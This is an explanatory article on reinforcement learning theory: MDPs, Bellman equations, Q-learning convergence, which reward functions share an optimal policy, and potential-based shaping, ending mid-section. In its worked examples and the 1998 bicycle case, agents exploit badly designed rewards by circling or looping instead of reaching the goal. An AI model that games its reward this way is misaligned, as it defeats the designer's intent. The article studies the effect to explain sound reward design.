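# Reward functions that share an optimal policy, and why discrete environments do not need reward shaping

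## Rewards, policies and optimal behaviour in finite environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. The designer of the task chooses the reward function, which is the rule for computing this number, and that choice determines which behaviour is best. Many reward functions make the same behaviour best. For example, doubling every reward does not change what the agent should do. In environments with finitely many states and actions, mathematicians can work out exactly which reward functions agree on the best behaviour. They can also determine whether an agent can find that behaviour without reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards along the way.

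### A journey home as a decision process

The standard model of such an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The MDP is finite when it has finitely many states and actions. "Markov" means that the probability of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and action.

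A commuter's journey home from the office can be modelled with four states: office, bus stop, station and home. From the office the commuter can walk to the bus stop, to the station by the high street, or to the station through the park. Each walk takes one step. At the bus stop the commuter can walk to the station or wait. If the commuter waits, a bus comes with probability 1/2 and reaches home within the step; otherwise the commuter is still at the stop one step later. At the station a train always leaves at once and reaches home in one step. Home is a terminal state, where the journey ends and no more reward follows.

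Suppose the reward is 1 on arriving home and 0 for everything else. This is a goal reward. Authors write reward functions in three forms, and the example shows how they differ:

- R(s, a, s′) depends on the state, the action and the state of arrival. It can pay 1 when the bus comes and 0 when it does not.
- R(s, a) ignores the state of arrival. Waiting at the stop then earns the average, 1/2, every time, and the expected return of every policy stays the same.
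- R(s) depends on the state alone. It could pay the commuter for being at home, but it could not charge more for one path to the station than for the other.

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards in one run: the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. If γ = 0.9 and a commuter's only reward is 1 for arriving home, the return is 1 when the trip takes one step, 0.9 when it takes two, and 0.81 when it takes three.

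The optimal value V*(s) is the best expected return from state s. Q*(s, a) is the best expected return from s when the agent takes action a first. Two equations connect them:

Q*(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (R(s, a, s′) + γ V*(s′)), summed over all s′

V*(s) = the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions a

Together they make up the Bellman optimality equation. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and the value of a state is the value of its best action.

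For the commuter, we can solve the equation backwards from home. The train is worth 1, so walking from the bus stop to the station is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If waiting is the best action at the stop, its value V satisfies V = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V, which gives V = 0.5/0.55, or about 0.909. This is more than the 0.9 for walking, so waiting is best.

| State | Action | Leads to | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
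| Office | Walk to the bus stop | Bus stop | 0.818 |
| Office | High street to the station | Station | 0.900 |
| Office | Park path to the station | Station | 0.900 |
| Bus stop | Wait | Home or bus stop, each with probability 1/2 | 0.909 |
| Bus stop | Walk to the station | Station | 0.900 |
| Station | Take the train | Home | 1.000 |

The action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action and the next best, is only 0.009 at the bus stop, and it comes entirely from the discount factor. Waiting gets the commuter home in two steps on average, the same as walking to the station and taking the train. But with γ = 0.9, a one-step journey returns 0.1 more than a two-step journey, while a three-step journey returns only 0.09 less, so waiting has a slightly higher expected return. If γ were 1, every policy in this example would have a return of 1 and be optimal, so the discount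 factor is as much a part of the task description as the reward is.

### Why one fixed action per state is enough

The problem's definition also allows policies that are random or depend on the past. The commuter might toss a coin at the office door, or give up after waiting for three buses. In *Markov Decision Processes*, Szepesvári (2023) proves that in a finite MDP with γ below 1, no such policy, however long its memory, beats the best policy that assigns one fixed action to each state.

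The proof uses an algorithm called value iteration. It starts with any guess at the value of every state. Each pass, called a sweep, puts the current values into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to compute new values for all states at once. If two guesses differ by at most d in any state, they differ by at most γd after one sweep. The rewards are the same for both guesses, so they cancel in the comparison. The discount multiplies the remaining difference by γ, and neither averaging over possible next states nor choosing the largest value over actions can increase it.

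Such a procedure is a contraction, so a sweep can leave only one set of values unchanged. That set is V*, because V* satisfies the Bellman equation. From any starting guess, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge to V*.

A policy that picks an action with the largest Q* in every state is worth V* in every state. By the Bellman equation, following it for one step and then collecting V* is worth exactly V*, and the same holds for any number of steps k. The V* collected after k steps is weighted by γ^k, which goes to zero as k grows, so the policy on its own is worth V*. Because the number of actions is finite, some action always attains the largest value, so the policy can be deterministic. It also doesn't need memory, because what happens next depends only on the current state and action. For example, the next bus comes with probability 1/2 whether the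 commuter has waited once or ten times.

The theorem does not guarantee a unique optimal policy. In the example, the two paths to the station tie, so there are two deterministic optimal policies, and any way of randomising between the paths is also optimal. Duplicating an action in every state also creates ties, because the copy is as good as the original (Szepesvári's lecture notes, *The Fundamental Theorem*). All optimal policies have the same value function, V*, which is the only solution of its equation. Q* is calculated directly from V*, so it is unique too.

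A looser definition of optimality allows even more policies. Skalse and colleagues rank policies by expected return from the starting distribution. If every journey starts at the office, an optimal commuter never reaches the bus stop, so an optimal policy can choose any action there. Szepesvári's stricter definition requires the best action in every state.

A given reward function thus determines one Q*, and Q* determines the set of optimal actions in each state. These are the actions with the largest Q* values in that state, so reward functions that produce different Q* values can still share the same optimal actions.

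### Specifying the behaviour and finding it

A sparse reward is zero at almost every step, like the commuter's goal reward, which is nonzero only at the end. A dense reward gives the agent some indication of progress at most steps. Some authors also call a reward sparse when it gives the same penalty at every step before the goal, since a constant penalty doesn't indicate whether the last action was good.

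Shaping means adding an extra reward F to the original reward R, so that the agent learns from R + F. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) trace the idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who in 1938 described building complex behaviour in animals by guiding them through simple acts. The notes say that shaping is usually used in reinforcement learning to speed up learning. The designer bases F on knowledge of the task, but *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) notes that naive shaping can change the optimal policy, so that the agent solves a different task from the one the designer intended.

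Even a very small bonus can change the commuter's best policy. Suppose the designer adds 0.1 for walking from the office to the bus stop, to encourage setting out. The value of that walk rises from 0.818 to 0.918, above the 0.9 for the walks to the station. The best policy now takes the bus, and the journey averages three steps instead of two. Shaping rewards of the form F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a number to each state, do not change which policies are optimal.

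Which policy is optimal depends on the reward function, the transition probabilities and γ, and one can compute it without training an agent. A reward function is correct for an intended policy, or set of policies, when exactly that policy or set is optimal under it. How long a particular learner takes to find the policy also depends on its algorithm, its starting estimates and how it explores. The goal reward is already correct for a commuter who wants the discounted journey home described above. Shaping can only help the learner find the policy faster, and careless shaping can make the wrong policy optimal.

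### Why a table of values needs no shaping

Tabular methods store a separate number for every state, or for every state and action. These methods provably do not need reward shaping. For value iteration, this follows from the contraction argument, where the rewards cancelled out, so the error shrinks by the factor γ per sweep whether the reward is sparse or dense.

If all values in the commuter example start at zero, the first sweep gives the station a value of 1, the bus stop 0.5 and the office 0. A commuter acting on these values would wrongly leave the bus stop for the station. The second sweep raises the bus stop and the office to 0.9. Waiting at the bus stop is then worth 0.905 and walking to the station 0.9, and every choice is already optimal, although the bus stop's value is still about 0.009 too low.

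The general guarantee is looser. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, *The Fundamental Theorem* bounds the error after k sweeps starting from zero by γ^k / (1 − γ). Reducing this bound to 0.01 takes 66 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 917 at γ = 0.99.

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities and rewards in advance. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does without them. The learner keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a). After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it changes a single entry:

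new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · the largest Q(s′, b) over all actions b)

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the latest evidence. Watkins and Dayan (1992) prove in *Q-Learning* that the whole table converges to Q* with probability 1 under three conditions. The rewards must be bounded, and the learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes for each entry must also add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as with 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The infinite sum lets the learner overcome any starting guess, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of chance die away.

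Their proof constructs an artificial decision process from the learner's past experiences, like a deck of cards with one experience written on each. The current table holds exactly the optimal values of this artificial process, which comes to resemble the real environment as the deck grows. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993; published in *Neural Computation* in 1994) reaches the result by a more general route. It treats each Q-learning update as a noisy but unbiased sample of a value-iteration step. The contraction moves the estimates towards the optimal values, and the shrinking step sizes average out the noise. Both papers extend the result to γ = 1 when the process is certain to end in a terminal state.

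None of these conditions requires intermediate rewards, and the goal reward meets the only one that concerns rewards. After the commuter's first train ride, the entry for taking the train rises above zero. The next walk to the station then raises the entry for that walk, because it leads to a state that now has value. Reward received at home spreads backwards through the table this way, with no extra signal from the designer. The same guarantee holds for a bad reward, so Q-learning converges to the slower journey if the bus stop carries the 0.1 bonus.

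The theorems do not bound how long learning takes. They also assume thorough exploration, which is slow when rewards are sparse because every entry that began at zero stays at zero until the agent first reaches the goal by chance. Watkins and Dayan concede that trying every action in every state infinitely often is a strong condition, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less. For a version of Q-learning that samples every state-action pair in each round, *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) gives an upper bound on the number of samples that grows as the number of states times the number of actions, divided by (1 − γ)⁴ε², where ε is the allowed error. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this bound by 10,000. The bound does not count the steps needed to reach the goal, because the learner can sample any state directly.

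The other gap is that a game such as chess has far too many positions for a table with one entry each. Designers instead use function approximation, replacing the table with a neural network or some other function in which one adjustment changes the estimates for many states. Watkins and Dayan warn that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly without a table.

A sparse reward can still succeed there, but only experiments can show whether it does. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two rewards for an agent that used images to bring a crystal into a target orientation. The dense reward depended on the direction and size of each move, while the sparse one gave −1 per step and +100 at the target. Over five training runs with each reward, the sparse-reward agent learned more slowly but caught up by the end of training.

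## One corridor, several rewards, the same best policy

In a short corridor, we can work out every value by hand. The corridor has four cells in a row, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, with a terminal goal just beyond cell 4. At each step, the agent moves left or right, and moving left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Nothing is random, and γ is 0.9. The designer wants the agent to move right in every cell.

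### Three rewards for the same behaviour

The goal reward is 1 on entering the goal and 0 otherwise. The step penalty gives a reward of -1 for every step, including the step into the goal. The left-move penalty gives -1 for each move left and 0 for each move right, with no additional reward for reaching the goal.

Under the goal reward, cell 4 is worth 1, and each earlier cell is worth 0.9 times the cell to its right. Moving left from cell 2 leads to cell 1, which is worth 0.729, so the move's Q* is 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.6561. Under the step penalty, cell 4 is worth −1 and cell 3 is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. Under the left-move penalty, an agent that always moves right is never penalised, so every cell is worth 0. A move left has a Q* of −1, because the agent can move right without penalty afterwards.

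| Reward | Cell | Q* of right (equal to V*) | Q* of left | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 1 | 0.729 | 0.6561 | 0.0729 |
| Goal reward | 2 | 0.81 | 0.6561 | 0.1539 |
| Goal reward | 3 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.171 |
| Goal reward | 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Step penalty | 1 | −3.439 | −4.0951 | 0.6561 |
| Step penalty | 2 | −2.71 | −4.0951 | 1.3851 |
| Step penalty | 3 | −1.9 | −3.439 | 1.539 |
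| Step penalty | 4 | −1 | −2.71 | 1.71 |
| Left-move penalty | 1 to 4 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Moving right has the higher value in every row, so "always right" is the only optimal policy under all three rewards. The optimal values still differ in sign: they are positive under one reward, negative under another and zero under the third. The goal reward and the step penalty share this policy because each extra step before the goal lowers the return under both. For these two rewards, the gap between the values of moving right and moving left is smallest in cell 1, where moving left wastes one step. In the other cells it wastes two, one to go left and one to come back.

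### A bonus that stops the agent from finishing

Suppose that, besides the goal reward, the designer gives a bonus c on every step, including the last. Moving right from cell 4 then returns 1 + c. An agent that never finishes collects c + 0.9c + 0.81c + ... = 10c. Never finishing is better when 10c > 1 + c, or c > 1/9.

The threshold is the same in every cell. A run that reaches the goal after k steps returns

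0.9^(k−1) + 10c(1 − 0.9^k) = 10c + 0.9^(k−1) · (1 − 9c)

The term 10c is the return of a run that never ends. If c is below 1/9, the other term is positive and shrinks with delay, so the agent should finish as soon as it can. If c is above 1/9, that term is negative, so the agent should never reach the goal. If c equals 1/9, every policy returns 10/9. The gaps shrink as c rises towards 1/9. With c = 0.1, "always right" is still optimal, but the smallest gap has fallen from 0.0729 to 0.0073.

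For a general discount factor γ, the threshold is (1 − γ)/γ, so at γ = 0.99 a bonus of just over 0.01 is enough to change the optimal policy. Without discounting, any positive bonus is enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) uses a reward of 1 on every step to show that an undiscounted return can be infinite whenever some policy might never reach the end.

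Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends, because it adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy from every state. It is also harmless if every run has the same fixed length. In the corridor, however, the agent controls how many steps it takes and therefore how many times it receives c, so the constant can change which policy is best.

The designer can fix the reward by continuing to give c at every step after the goal, forever, or by giving the equivalent lump sum on arrival. This is a special case of potential-based shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in tasks that end, the potential left at the end must not depend on the agent's actions, and that the standard way to ensure this is to set Φ to zero in every terminal state. If Φ is −10c in every cell and 0 at the goal, F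 = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) gives c for each move inside the corridor and 10c for the move into the goal. The larger final reward replaces the bonuses the agent gives up by finishing.

*Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Sundara Raman and colleagues, 2022) turns the same comparison into a design rule for tasks with goals, obstacles and ordinary "background" states. The goal reward must exceed the background reward divided by 1 − γ, which is the return from wandering forever. The obstacle reward must be lower than that return. If the background reward is c and the goal reward is 1 + c, the goal condition gives the corridor's threshold of 1/9.

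The second half of the rule matters when a task can also end badly. Zhou and colleagues use a small grid from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which has a goal and a lava cell. One of their examples gives −1 for lava, −0.9 for an ordinary cell and 0 for the goal, with γ = 0.9. Although this ranks the cells sensibly, wandering forever returns −9, which is worse than the −1 for falling straight into the lava. They also tested 1,000 random rewards that ranked lava below ordinary cells and ordinary cells below the goal. In 90.5% of cases, the resulting policy was strictly worse than some other policy, which reached the goal sooner or more surely without meeting the lava any earlier. The rule is sufficient but not necessary, so a reward that breaks it can still work.

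*DERAIL* (2020), a set of test tasks for programs that learn rewards or imitate behaviour, isolates the effect in an environment with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the run. It should keep alternating if each step earns +1, and end the run immediately if each step earns −1. A program that gives every state a negative reward in both versions therefore does well on the −1 version and badly on the +1 version.

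The constant can also cause problems when a program estimates the rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies programs that do this from people's preferences between pieces of behaviour. Under the preference model it examines, adding a constant to the estimates doesn't change how well they fit the preferences, but it can change whether ending the task is desirable. Its remedy is to add transitions that lead from the terminal state back to itself for ever with reward 0. In its experiments, learning with these transitions brought the largest estimates closer to zero.

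Robot designers use the same effect on purpose. A walking robot's run usually ends early because the robot has fallen, so a bonus for continuing rewards it for staying upright. *HuMBLE* (2026) includes a constant survival reward for this reason. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, then tested all three versions without the bonus. The version trained with 1 did best. With 0 the walker struggled to discover a basic gait, and with 5 it exploited the bonus and neglected the rest of the reward. Changing the bonus changes both the task and how easily the learner explores, so this result doesn't show that a survival bonus is necessary for the right gait to be optimal.

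### Without discounting, every move ties

With the goal reward, a shorter trip is better only because of the discount, as in the commuter's journey. If γ is 1, every cell in the corridor is worth 1, because the agent can still reach the goal from any of them. Moving left, or bumping into the wall in cell 1, still leaves the agent in a cell worth 1, so all eight entries of Q* are 1 and all actions tie.

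When γ = 1, an agent that picks an action with the largest Q* can fail completely. If it breaks ties by going left, it ends up in cell 1, stays there forever and earns nothing, although every move it makes has the largest Q* available. The proof that such an agent is optimal relied on γ^k going to zero, but here γ^k is always 1. The Bellman equation also no longer has a unique solution. Assigning 5 to all four cells satisfies it too, because each cell can get the value 5 from a neighbour.

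In an exercise from the Technical University of Munich, a robot gets +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, without discounting. After some training, it shows no improvement. One explanation is that a slow escape earns the same return as a fast one.

An agent that goes left 99% of the time and right 1% of the time still reaches the goal eventually, so its expected return is 1. If it always goes left, its expected return drops to 0. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) traces such jumps to policies where a state that the agent would eventually leave for good becomes one that it keeps revisiting. The paper proves that if rewards are never negative, these jumps cannot occur at an optimal policy. The corridor is consistent with this result, because "always left" is not optimal.

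The step penalty avoids this problem. At γ = 1, it gives the cells values of −4, −3, −2 and −1, and the gap is 1 in cell 1 and 2 in every other cell. The left-move penalty also keeps its gap of 1.

### Every deterministic policy has a correct reward

The left-move penalty is one case of a construction that works in any finite MDP. For any deterministic policy π, let R(s, a) be 0 if a is the action π chooses in s, and −1 otherwise. No return can be above 0, and π gets a return of 0 from every state, so V* is 0 everywhere. Any other action has reward −1 and leads to states with value 0, so its Q* is −1 whatever the transition probabilities are. So π is the only optimal policy, and the action gap is 1 in every state.

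If the reward may depend on the state and the action, a correct reward always exists for a deterministic policy. But to write this reward, the designer must already know the right action in every state, whereas the goal reward requires only a description of the goal.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, uses a more general version of the construction. Choose any table of numbers Q(s, a), and define

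R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (the largest Q(s′, b) over all actions b), summed over all s′

This is the Bellman equation solved for the reward, so the chosen table is the Q* of the reward it produces. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can therefore choose the size of the gap in each state as well as the best action. Many tables share the same best actions, so many rewards make the same policy optimal.

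A reward on states alone, R(s), cannot make every policy uniquely optimal. Imagine two rooms, A and B, where the agent can either stay or switch rooms, and the intended policy is to stay in both. Staying and switching earn the same immediate reward, so staying is strictly better in A only if A is worth more than B, and strictly better in B only if B is worth more than A. Both can't be true. The best a designer can do is make the rooms equal, but then switching is optimal too. A reward on state-action pairs, R(s, a), can make staying strictly better in both rooms by giving a reward of −1 for each switch and 0 for staying.

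The corridor doesn't have this difficulty. A designer can make "always right" optimal by attaching a reward to the goal state alone.

### How much error the best policy survives

Designers rarely know the right numbers exactly, and programs that estimate rewards from data make errors. Suppose the reward for each state and action changes by at most e, and let D be the largest resulting change in any entry of Q*. In the Bellman equation, the immediate reward moves by at most e and the best next values by at most D, so D is at most e + γD. Rearranging gives

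D ≤ e/(1 − γ)

Xu gives the same proof, which does not need a finite environment, and describes the bound as a standard result of dynamic programming.

In the worst case, the best action's value falls by D and the next-best action's value rises by D, so the best action remains best if 2e/(1 − γ) is smaller than the action gap. For the goal reward in the corridor, 20e must be below 0.0729, so "always right" remains uniquely optimal if every error is below about 0.0036. The limit is about 0.033 for the step penalty and 0.05 for the left-move penalty.

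These figures are comparable because each of the three rewards spans a range of 1. Multiplying a reward by ten would multiply its gap and its tolerance by ten without making the task more robust. Solutions for a Stanford reinforcement learning course use this kind of rescaling to bring all values between 0 and 1 without changing the optimal policy.

The bound is conservative. The most harmful change of size e in the corridor adds e to every left move and subtracts e from every right move. Staying in cell 1 forever then returns 10e, while walking to the goal returns 0.729 − 3.439e. The walk is better until e reaches about 0.054, which is 15 times the guaranteed tolerance. The constant bonus had to reach 0.111 before it changed the best policy, because it raises the reward for right moves as well as left ones.

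When only a single entry changes, the gap is the exact limit. A bonus below 0.0729 for bumping into the wall in cell 1 does not change the best policy. With a larger bonus, the best policy is to bump into the wall forever.

### When several paths are equally good

A gap of zero gives no protection. Suppose an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid, with a terminal goal in the top right. It can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it in place. With the goal reward and γ = 0.9, all six four-move paths to the goal are optimal. Moving up and moving right tie in four of the eight cells outside the goal, and the other four cells each have a single best action. So 2⁴ = 16 of the 65,536 deterministic policies are optimal.

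If moving up from the start earns an extra 0.001, the three of the six paths that begin with a move right are no longer optimal, and neither are half of the 16 policies. Any positive bonus has this effect, however small. Xu proves more generally that if two actions tie for best in some state, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either of them the only best one, so any rule for selecting a single optimal policy must be discontinuous in the reward.

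The smallest gap between the tied best actions and the next best action is again 0.0729. It occurs at the start, where bumping into a wall wastes one step. By the same argument as in the corridor, errors below 0.0036 can remove some shortest paths from the optimal set but cannot add a detour to it.

Whether the loss matters depends on what the designer wanted. If any shortest path will do, the agent with the 0.001 bonus still behaves well. But if the designer wanted all six paths to be equally good, for instance so that several robots spread out over the grid, the bonus makes the reward incorrect.

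*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction precise by defining a task as a set of acceptable policies and giving two standards for a reward that captures it. Under the stricter "equal" standard, every acceptable policy must be optimal from the start state and every other policy must be worse. Under the "range" standard, acceptable policies may differ in return as long as each beats every unacceptable one. If the acceptable policies are those that take a shortest path from the start, the goal reward meets both standards, but the version with the bonus meets only the range standard.

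They also give a method that finds a reward for a set of policies under the equal standard. For each acceptable policy, and each policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action, it computes the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted. Each policy's return is then a sum of the unknown rewards, weighted by these visit counts. A linear program, a standard way to optimize under linear constraints, searches for rewards that give the acceptable policies equal returns and the neighbouring policies lower returns, by as large a margin as possible. If no such reward exists, the method reports that.

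Abel and colleagues tried the method on the Russell and Norvig grid of a dozen cells, with fire in place of lava and a 35% chance that the agent slips sideways. They specified two very cautious policies as acceptable. Next to the fire, both policies choose a safe direction and rely on a slip to make progress. Q-learning with the computed reward quickly found one of the two. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, Q-learning came close but on average never matched them exactly, because that reward makes somewhat different policies optimal.

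### What a finite environment guarantees

In a finite MDP with one best action in every state, each state has a positive gap, and because there are finitely many states, the smallest gap is also positive. *Sharp Gaussian Approximation for Q-Learning* (2026) uses this fact. Together with the perturbation bound, it implies that small enough errors in the rewards of any such task don't change the best policy.

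The guarantee doesn't cover how much better the best action is than the other one. In a corridor of n cells, the smallest gap between their values is 0.1 × 0.9^(n−1) for the goal reward and 0.9^n for the step penalty.

| Cells | Goal reward | Step penalty | Left-move penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0729 | 0.6561 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0387 | 0.3487 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.0135 | 0.1216 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.00057 | 0.0052 | 1 |
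| 100 | 0.000003 | 0.000027 | 1 |

*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) reports the same pattern for a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95, where the gap is about 0.0024 for a goal reward and 0.0485 for a step penalty. The goal reward remains correct at any length, but in a corridor of 100 cells the perturbation bound covers only errors below about 0.00000015.

With infinitely many states, the gaps can be positive in almost every state and still have no positive lower bound. For example, suppose an agent can start at any point in a ten-metre passage and chooses which end to exit from. Each exit gives a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per metre walked. At 4.9 metres from the left exit, going left is better by about 0.012. At 4.99 metres the difference is about 0.0012, and at the midpoint it is zero. Any error in the reward for one exit, however small,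 therefore changes the best choice at some positions near the middle.

This failure is often mild, because choosing the wrong exit from near the midpoint barely reduces the return. Zhang, Imani and Lan (2026), in *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates*, observe that in continuous or very large environments, states that are irrelevant to the objective can drive the smallest gap to zero. They propose measuring this gap only over the states that matter, such as those the agent visits.

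Continuous actions remove the gap in value between the best action and the next best. If an agent can steer at any angle, and values vary smoothly with the angle, there is no next best action, because angles ever closer to the best one have values ever closer to the best value.

Goal rewards face a more serious problem in continuous spaces. In a finite environment, if the agent can reach the goal from some state, then some policy reaches it with positive probability within as many steps as there are non-terminal states, so the goal reward gives that state a positive value. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, points out that this fails for a reward of 1 at a single point of a continuous space. A policy with any randomness usually has probability 0 of hitting that exact point, so every Q-value is 0. All policies are then equally good, and the reward doesn't specify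 a task.

Giving the goal some width makes the value positive again, but possibly tiny. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* (Blier and Ollivier, 2021) shows that with noise in n dimensions, the values for a goal of radius ε shrink in proportion to ε^n. In six dimensions, halving the radius divides them by about 64. Dividing the reward by the volume of the goal region compensates for this and keeps the values meaningful even as the radius goes to zero.

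Deterministic environments are an exception. If the right action leads exactly to the goal, the optimal value isn't zero even when the goal is a single point, and the goal reward is still correct. But a learner that explores at random will almost never see the reward. In an experiment by Blier and Ollivier, a standard method that relied on observing such rewards could no longer learn once the environment had six dimensions.

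## How a bicycle rewarded for progress learned to ride in circles

In the corridor, a constant bonus could change the best policy because a slower agent collected it more often. The total bonus for progress is limited by the agent's starting distance from the goal only if the agent is penalized for moving away. Otherwise, it can move away, approach again and collect more, as two researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen found in 1998.

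### Learning to balance, then learning to steer

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent first had to stay upright, and then also ride to a target, which was 1,000 metres away according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024). They used Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that updates each estimate using the action the agent takes next. The λ version also adjusts the estimates for other recent actions.

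The balancing task had a sparse reward. Randløv (1998) explains in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?") that the agent received a penalty when the bicycle fell over and no other reward. At each step, the agent observed the bicycle's lean, how it was changing, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift the rider's weight to one side.

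In the first 151 attempts of one training run, the longest ride was seven metres. The 40 agents fell an average of about 500 times each before they could balance for 1,000 seconds, when Randløv stopped the training. The simulated bicycle had a vertical front fork, which simplified the equations but made balancing harder. Even so, the agents learned to balance without any reward for partial success.

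A penalty for falling gives no information about where to go, so for the second task Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the target. In their first experiments they did not penalise it for driving away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their report that the agent kept circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They add that their reward function rewarded this behaviour.

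Suppose a simplified reward gives the agent one point for every metre it gets closer to a distant target and takes nothing away when it moves farther from it. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, the bicycle gets about 40 metres closer during half of each lap and 40 metres farther away during the other half. It therefore earns about 40 points per lap and ends where it started. After 25 laps it has earned about as many points for progress as it would on the whole 1,000-metre ride, and it can earn more by continuing to circle.

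More training or a better learning algorithm would not fix this fault, because circling increases the reward that the learner is trained to maximise.

### The same fault in a row of states

Klassen's slides reproduce the problem with four states in a row and a terminal goal after the fourth. Every move has a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which has a reward of 100. Without discounting, the direct route from the first state returns −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97, and each step back adds two moves and lowers the return by 2.

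Now suppose the designer adds 3 to every forward move before the goal. Those moves then earn 2 each, and the direct route returns 106. But a step forward followed by a step back earns 2 − 1 = 1 and leaves the agent where it started. After 107 such rounds, the agent has earned more than the direct route returns. Each further round adds 1 more, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal.

A designer who tests the bonus with a low discount factor may not notice this fault. With γ = 0.9, moving back and forth forever between the first two states returns about 5.8 and the direct route returns about 78.3, so the best policy goes to the goal despite the faulty bonus. With γ = 0.999, endless looping returns about 501 and the direct route about 106. The two returns are equal at a γ of about 0.995.

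Giving the agent a reward of −3 for every step back fixes the problem. The total reward for a round trip is then −2, as it was under the original reward.

| Move or route | Original reward | With +3 for progress | With +3 forward and −3 back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, before the goal | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Back | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Into the goal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One step forward and one back | −2 | 1 | −2 |
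| Direct route from the first state | 97 | 106 | 106 |

### A potential for every state

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A shaping reward of this form is potential-based. In Klassen's repaired row, the four states have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has potential 9. With γ = 1, the shaping reward is 3 for each forward move between the four states, −3 for each move back, and 0 for the move into the goal.

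The term "potential" comes from physics. The energy needed to move a weight against gravity depends only on its starting and final heights, so a round trip produces no net gain. Here, the potential Φ corresponds to height. For the bicycle, a designer could set Φ to minus the distance from the target. Without discounting, the agent would then lose as much shaping reward riding away from the target on each circle as it gained riding toward it.

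The γ in the formula accounts for timing. The agent gains γ times a state's potential when it enters the state, and loses the full potential when it leaves one step later. Discounting that loss by one step also gives γ times the potential, so the two amounts cancel.

Individual shaping rewards can look odd. With γ = 0.99 and Φ equal to minus the distance, a bicycle that stays 1,000 metres from the target earns 0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = 10 points at every step, although it makes no progress. Over an endless run, the discounted total is 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000. A bicycle that rides straight to the target from the same distance also collects a discounted total of 1,000 from the shaping reward, so staying away gives no advantage.

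### Why the best policy stays the same

The first proof adds up the shaping rewards along a run. Over three steps, starting in s₀, they are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This is called a telescoping sum. After T steps it equals γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), as *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) also shows. If γ is below 1 and the run never ends, the first term goes to zero because the potentials in a finite environment are bounded, leaving only −Φ(s₀).

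The agent's policy does not affect the starting state, so potential-based shaping changes every policy's return from that state by the same amount. The ranking of policies, from best to worst, therefore stays the same. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, which matters because learners often stop before they reach the optimum.

The second proof uses the Bellman equation for the original reward:

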